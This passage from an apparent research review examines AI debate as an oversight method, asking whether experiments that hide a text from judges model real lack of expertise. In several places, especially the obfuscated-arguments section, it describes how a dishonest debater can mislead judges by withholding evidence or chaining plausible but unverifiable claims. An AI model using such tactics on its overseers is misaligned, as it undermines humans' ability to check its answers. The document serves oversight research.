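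| Judges | 21 selected people, many debates each | 51 selected people, about nine debates each | One debate each, no practice |
| Accuracy | 60% → 88% | 63% → 70% | 41% → 58% |
| Share of the gap closed | 70% | 19% | 28% |

Using all 324 of the people who read a debate in the technology experiments, the last figure falls to 20%.

The studies differ in too many ways for the table to show that a real gap in knowledge is harder to close than an artificial one. Weak debaters are unlikely to be the main reason, since Claude Opus 4.5 is a much newer model than GPT-4-Turbo. False beliefs aren't the whole reason either, because judges who began with the true broad belief still finished at only 70%. The lack of checkable evidence is a more likely reason. Khan and colleagues' judges could rely on the quotes, while a judge of the Concorde debate had to decide which of two confident accounts of aviation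 history to believe. Practice may matter too. To separate these causes, an experimenter could give the same judges the same scientific claims with and without quotes from a source that both sides accept.

### No specialists at the top of the scale

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have put lay judges through an oversight protocol on real scientific claims and also given specialists the same questions. Some studies do only one of these. *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026) had ten laypeople and five physicians rate chatbots' answers to the kind of questions patients ask. The laypeople rated every model favourably and barely distinguished between them. For ChatGPT, laypeople found answers harder to understand when physicians had rated them more accurate and complete. The study did not try to help the laypeople judge better.

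*ChemExplain* (2026) tested only specialists, not lay judges, and its results show how much the ceiling depends on who counts as a specialist. Eight chemists answered 600 questions drawn from research papers and averaged 73.3%, but one scored 94.1% within his own field. At least five of the eight chose the official answer on 94.0% of the questions, so a majority vote would also have scored far higher than a typical chemist in the group.

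The choice of comparison score can change whether a protocol is judged effective. Suppose a debate raised outsiders' accuracy on GPQA from 34% to 54%. That increase would close 65% of the gap to the specialists' raw score, 50% of the gap to their adjusted score, and 30% of the gap to a perfect score.

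## What a hidden text leaves out of a real lack of expertise

Judges of hidden stories finished well ahead of lay judges of scientific claims, and no experiment has yet isolated the reason. Researchers who hide a text still hope to learn something about overseers who lack expertise. Their argument, which they rarely spell out, runs roughly like this:

1. A person who oversees a system that knows more cannot check its answers alone.
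2. Hiding the source leaves a judge equally unable to check an answer.
3. So a protocol that helps a judge without the source should also help an overseer without the expertise.

Because existing systems were mostly weaker than people, Irving and colleagues explicitly proposed replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues describe their judges as lacking information but "otherwise as capable" as the debaters. They concede that access to information is only one way in which future models may be stronger.

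Few people dispute that overseers will often be unable to check answers, but it is doubtful that hiding a text from them is equivalent to a real lack of expertise. Suppose two people can't say what a letter contains, one because it is in a locked drawer and the other because it is in Hungarian. They would do equally badly in a quiz about the letter. A key would help only the first person, while someone reading the letter aloud in English would help both. An accuracy score from the first person therefore doesn't show whether a protocol only gives access to a text or would also help someone who couldn't understand it.

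### Handing over the source

A judge who hasn't read a story can catch up by reading it. Kenton and colleagues found that all four of their judges did best when they could read the hidden article, and that debate had little or no benefit on tasks where nothing was hidden. Hiding the text biases experiments in favour of debate, because debaters pass parts of it on to the judge, and almost any way of passing text to a competent reader will raise her score.

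Michael and colleagues limited quotes and penalized judges for extra rounds to keep them from reading the whole story. But a debater could still quote the one paragraph the judge needed.

A better defence is that some real oversight problems have exactly this form. Irving and colleagues mention a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky that might support a theory of the early universe, and a question about every web page on the internet. An overseer could look at any small part of either, but never the whole. A hidden story is a scaled-down version of this kind of problem, so the results should carry over fairly well. But the overseer in these examples lacks the time to read everything, and the results are much less informative about an overseer who could read everything and still not understand it.

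### Evidence that nobody can forge

Debaters in hidden-story experiments can prove what is in the text because software verifies their quotes. Irving and colleagues considered something like this essential, noting that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1985) modeled this situation in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. Their decision-maker depends on people who have a stake in her decision and can withhold facts but can't fake them.

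Suppose a buyer must decide whether to accept a machine. Five inspectors have each signed a report, and she should accept the machine only if at least three reports are favourable. Only two of them are favourable. The seller wants her to accept the machine, and can withhold any of the reports but can't alter them.

- If she hears only from the seller, he shows the two favourable reports. A trusting buyer sees nothing but good news and wrongly accepts.
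- A sceptical buyer who knows that five reports exist asks why three are missing. She assumes they are unfavourable and correctly refuses. Had there been three favourable reports, the seller would have shown all three.
- A buyer who doesn't know how many reports exist can't reason this way. But if a rival firm wants her to refuse, it will show her the three unfavourable reports. She then only has to count.

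One biased source can therefore be enough if the judge knows what evidence to expect and assumes that any evidence the source withholds would weaken its case. The judge needs less of this knowledge and scepticism when there are two sources with sufficiently opposed interests.

The model fits the hidden-story results well. A consultant can leave out a damaging passage without the judge noticing, but in a debate the opponent supplies it. In this model, disclosure requires opposed sources but not rebuttals, which explains why most of debate's advantage in the self-play study by Arnesen and colleagues remained when the judge read two consultants who never answered each other.

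Now suppose the inspectors wrote in a technical notation that the buyer can't read. The seller and the rival again show her all five reports, and each insists that most of them support its side. Competition has given her all the information, but she still lacks the skill to interpret it, so she can only guess who is right. Hidden-story experiments don't test this case, because the quotes are in ordinary English.

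Certified quotes make debate look more effective than it would be in fields where nobody can certify the evidence. In the COVID-19 debates, a genuine citation proved only that somebody had published a claim. Relying on quotes can also make debate look less effective, since some correct answers are hard to support with a quote. Khan and colleagues reply that other fields could use other tools, which is convincing for software but less so for a disputed diagnosis.

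### Understanding the evidence

A judge has to understand evidence as well as trust it. On logic puzzles, the judge in Kenton and colleagues' study often failed to use correct criticisms from the honest debater. Judges seldom have this difficulty with quotes from a 1950s science-fiction story, so experiments that hide the story probably overstate how well lay judges would do with technical evidence.

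Irving and colleagues anticipated the objection and partly answered it. They imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that the "free functor" from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. One of them then denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that this debater is wrong, because the free functor's uniqueness follows from the form of the statements they agreed on.

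They expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and asked whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand. Experiments from 2020, described in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), give some reason for doubt. Each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

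Small checks also give a person many chances to make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues analyse a protocol in which a person questions a model and rejects its claim at the first failed check. They prove that the probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly. If the model always answers adequately and the person handles 95% of checks correctly, this lower bound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, after ten checks. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they lower the bound for true ones. Dividing a problem into smaller checks therefore helps only if each check becomes sufficiently easier.

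An expert's reasons may not divide into such checks. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on debates between people, Barnes and Christiano argue that experts are justifiably 90% sure of far more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step. Experts use concepts that compress a long argument into a short one, and they often trust those concepts from experience rather than deriving them from simpler ones. For example, a radiologist may know that a shadow is harmless because she has seen hundreds like it, but she has no passage to quote as evidence.

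### Knowing that one doesn't know

People who haven't read a story know that they haven't. Michael and colleagues' judges nearly always began close to 50–50 and had no opinion to defend. In a real field, people can be ignorant without realizing it. Carro and colleagues' judges with false general beliefs started far below chance, and many of the lay researchers Recchia and colleagues tested grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after looking for evidence for 20 minutes.

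Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. Debate is vulnerable to it because a single debate follows only one line of argument. If the honest debater's case depends on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't, nobody argues for that premise.

Starting without opinions probably raises the judges' final accuracy, but it doesn't necessarily exaggerate how much they gain from a debate, because people who start out wrong have more room to improve. Carro and colleagues' misinformed judges gained more points of accuracy than the other judges but were still much less accurate at the end.

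Defenders can reply that experimenters could select better judges, train them, or have several of them vote, all of which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. But voting reduces only scattered errors, and it makes errors that most judges share more frequent. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If a misconception makes each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. A debate therefore has to raise misinformed judges' accuracy above 50% before voting helps. A jury with varied beliefs might avoid the problem, and Carro and colleagues cite recent theoretical work that recommends one for this reason.

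### A judge who lacks only time

The theory behind debate concerns a different kind of judge from the one in hidden-story experiments. Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This is the usual mathematical stand-in for a feasible amount of work. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The judge sees the full question but can't do all of the calculation needed to answer it.

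If this judge can only check a single proposed answer and the evidence for it, she can settle the problems in NP. If two debaters take turns and she judges the outcome, she can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is generally believed to be far larger than NP.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 25 primes below 100, but Alice claims there are 26.

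1. The judge asks how many are below 50. Alice says 15, which is true, so she is committed to 11 between 50 and 99.
2. Bob knows that there are only ten in that range and points to it.
3. Alice now says that six are between 50 and 74. This is also true, and commits her to five between 75 and 99, where there are four. Bob points to the upper range again.
4. After about seven splits, they reach a single number. Alice has to maintain that 91 is prime, and the judge finds that it is 7 × 13.

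The judge has done some addition and one small check. For a range of a billion numbers, about 30 splits would be enough.

*Debate is efficient with your time* examines how little such a judge needs to read. In its simplest proof, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation, and Bob names one that doesn't follow from the steps before it. If there are a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which step Bob means. She then reads three more bits, which are Alice's result for that step and its two inputs. No method can do much better, because the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits to settle any question whose answer depends on all n bits of the input.

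This result doesn't predict how people would do as judges. Michael and colleagues' judges read sessions of about 1,000 words, and a sentence in an argument can be misread, while a bit in the proof has an exact meaning. The judge in the proof may also inspect any bit of the input, and the theorem counts how often she does. A judge in a hidden-story experiment can see only the parts of the story that a debater quotes. The paper containing the proof leaves open whether debates between language models would show the same efficiency.

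Still, in both the prime-counting debate and the story debate, the debaters reduce a large dispute to a small piece that the judge can check. A defender of hiding the text could fairly say that this is what the experiments need to reproduce. The reduction requires an honest debater who can find the right piece. The theory guarantees this by giving Bob unlimited computing power, and the experiments more or less guarantee it by giving him a short story.

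### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tested the 2018 proposal with people debating physics problems. They found that the dishonest side could often exploit real debaters' limits by building an argument that both debaters knew had to be wrong somewhere, though neither could say where. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

One of Barnes and Christiano's examples uses a number so large that nobody has factored it. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and supports this by claiming that it has no factor below some value X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these supporting claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool anyone, because it looks so different from an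 honest argument. In their physics examples, the honest and dishonest arguments looked much more alike.

They also described a general method. The dishonest debater picks supporting claims that sound like something an honest person would say. Each claim would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The debater can then use the false ones to derive nearly anything, without knowing which ones they are.

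The honest debater can reply only that every step has a small chance of being wrong, which is a weak reply because it also applies to honest arguments. Suppose a conclusion needs 30 independent steps, each with a 98% chance of being right. The conclusion then has only a 55% chance of being right (0.98³⁰), yet no step looks suspicious. In one pair of physics arguments, the debaters had each written out about 30 steps and covered less than half of the material. The largest disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100% and 96%. To reach the right verdict, a judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident about a step, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect.

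A short story can hardly produce this problem, because the honest debater can search all 5,000 words or so for the passage that exposes a false claim, though debaters sometimes overlooked it. Michael and colleagues' limit of 750 characters per speech also leaves little room for a 30-step argument, and they used only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted when an argument is small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it has many flaws. The arguments in hidden-story debates are small enough to search, so the success of these debates doesn't show how well debate would work on long arguments.

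Defenders now have a better reply than they did in 2020, but it is theoretical. Researchers first worked on protocols for debaters with realistic limits. In one, described in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the debaters also run in polynomial time and the verifier consults human judgement relatively rarely. That protocol works for a limited class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader class by ruling out fragile arguments.

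In their protocol, Alice divides a claim into sub-claims, and Bob may choose one to pursue. If he instead shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to mistakes in individual sub-claims, she loses. In their example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it.

- Alice says that 66 of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 are false. A paper chosen at random exposes her at least 26% of the time, and ten random choices expose her about 95% of the time.
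- Alice says that 50 of the papers do. A single false one would now overturn the result, and a random choice might find it only 2% of the time. Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive, and wins.

The saving grows when sub-claims have sub-claims of their own. If each claim splits into 99 others, there are 970,299 to check at the third level. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of choosing a false one at each level, he reaches a false claim at the bottom about once in 64 attempts.

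Under this restriction, an honest debater also loses if her only argument is fragile. A proof with 30 necessary steps is as fragile as a 30-step argument can be. Li and colleagues think the restriction is reasonable, because one should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at every step and fails if any one judgement is wrong. They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better, so further progress would have to use some knowledge of how people judge. An experiment on this protocol would need questions with many separate pieces of evidence, so a question about a story wouldn't be suitable if its answer depends on one passage.

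### When hiding a text is harsher than real ignorance

Most of the differences so far make hidden-text results look too good, but some make them look too bad. Laypeople judging a claim about medicine or aviation usually know something relevant, while a judge of an invented story has only the debate to rely on. If a debater says that a Soviet spy in the story had a secret ally, no general knowledge makes this more or less likely.

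They can also look things up. Recchia and colleagues' unaided researchers reached 73% on law, surgery and an invented language after 20 minutes per question with a search engine, whereas no amount of time helps a person who isn't allowed to see the story. (Outsiders who tried GPQA's science questions gained much less from the web, so this depends heavily on the field.)

Real overseers can also learn over time. Someone who supervises a system's legal work for a year will learn a good deal of law, but Michael and colleagues prevented this kind of learning by giving each judge only one question per story.

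Taking all this away probably lowers the accuracy that judges reach with a protocol, so a hidden-text experiment can underestimate how well overseers would do. It also lowers the accuracy that judges reach without the protocol, which can make the protocol look more helpful than it is. A judge who reaches 85% is 35 points above a baseline of 50%, but only 12 points above the 73% that a layperson might reach with a search engine.

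### Checks that make a design more informative

Experimenters can't remove all these differences, but they can measure several of them at modest cost.

- Floor: test the same kind of judges on the same questions without the protocol, and give them what a real overseer would have. For laypeople, this usually includes a search engine.
- Ceiling: give the questions and the full source to people who can use it, and don't borrow a figure from an earlier study with different questions. In a technical field, these people need to be specialists.
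- Deference: when the model chooses its own answer, report the deference baseline (the model's own accuracy), and give the judges' accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers.
- Prior beliefs: ask judges what they think, and how confident they are, before they see any arguments. This shows how many people the protocol moved in each direction. Irving and colleagues also suggest asking again after successive statements. If each new statement still reverses the judge's opinion at the end, the debate hasn't settled anything and the verdict depends on who spoke last.
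- Source: run the same questions with and without the source, while the debaters have it in both cases. Kenton and colleagues' two versions of GPQA fall short of this, because the debaters have the explanation in only one version and no judge both reads it and sees a debate.

The last check most directly separates an information gap from a skill gap. The table shows three invented sets of results.

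| Judge's accuracy | Field A | Field B | Field C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source, no debate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| No source, debate | 80% | 62% | 60% |
| Source, no debate | 85% | 60% | 60% |
| Source and debate | 85% | 75% | 60% |
| Specialists with the source | 87% | 95% | 95% |

In field A, the judges lacked little except the source, and debate gave them part of it more slowly than reading would have. In fields B and C, they had a real skill gap, since they were still 35 points behind the specialists after reading the source. Debate closed part of that gap in field B and none of it in field C. An experiment that only hid the source would have shown a gain from debate in all three fields, with the largest gain in field A, where an overseer could have done without debate.
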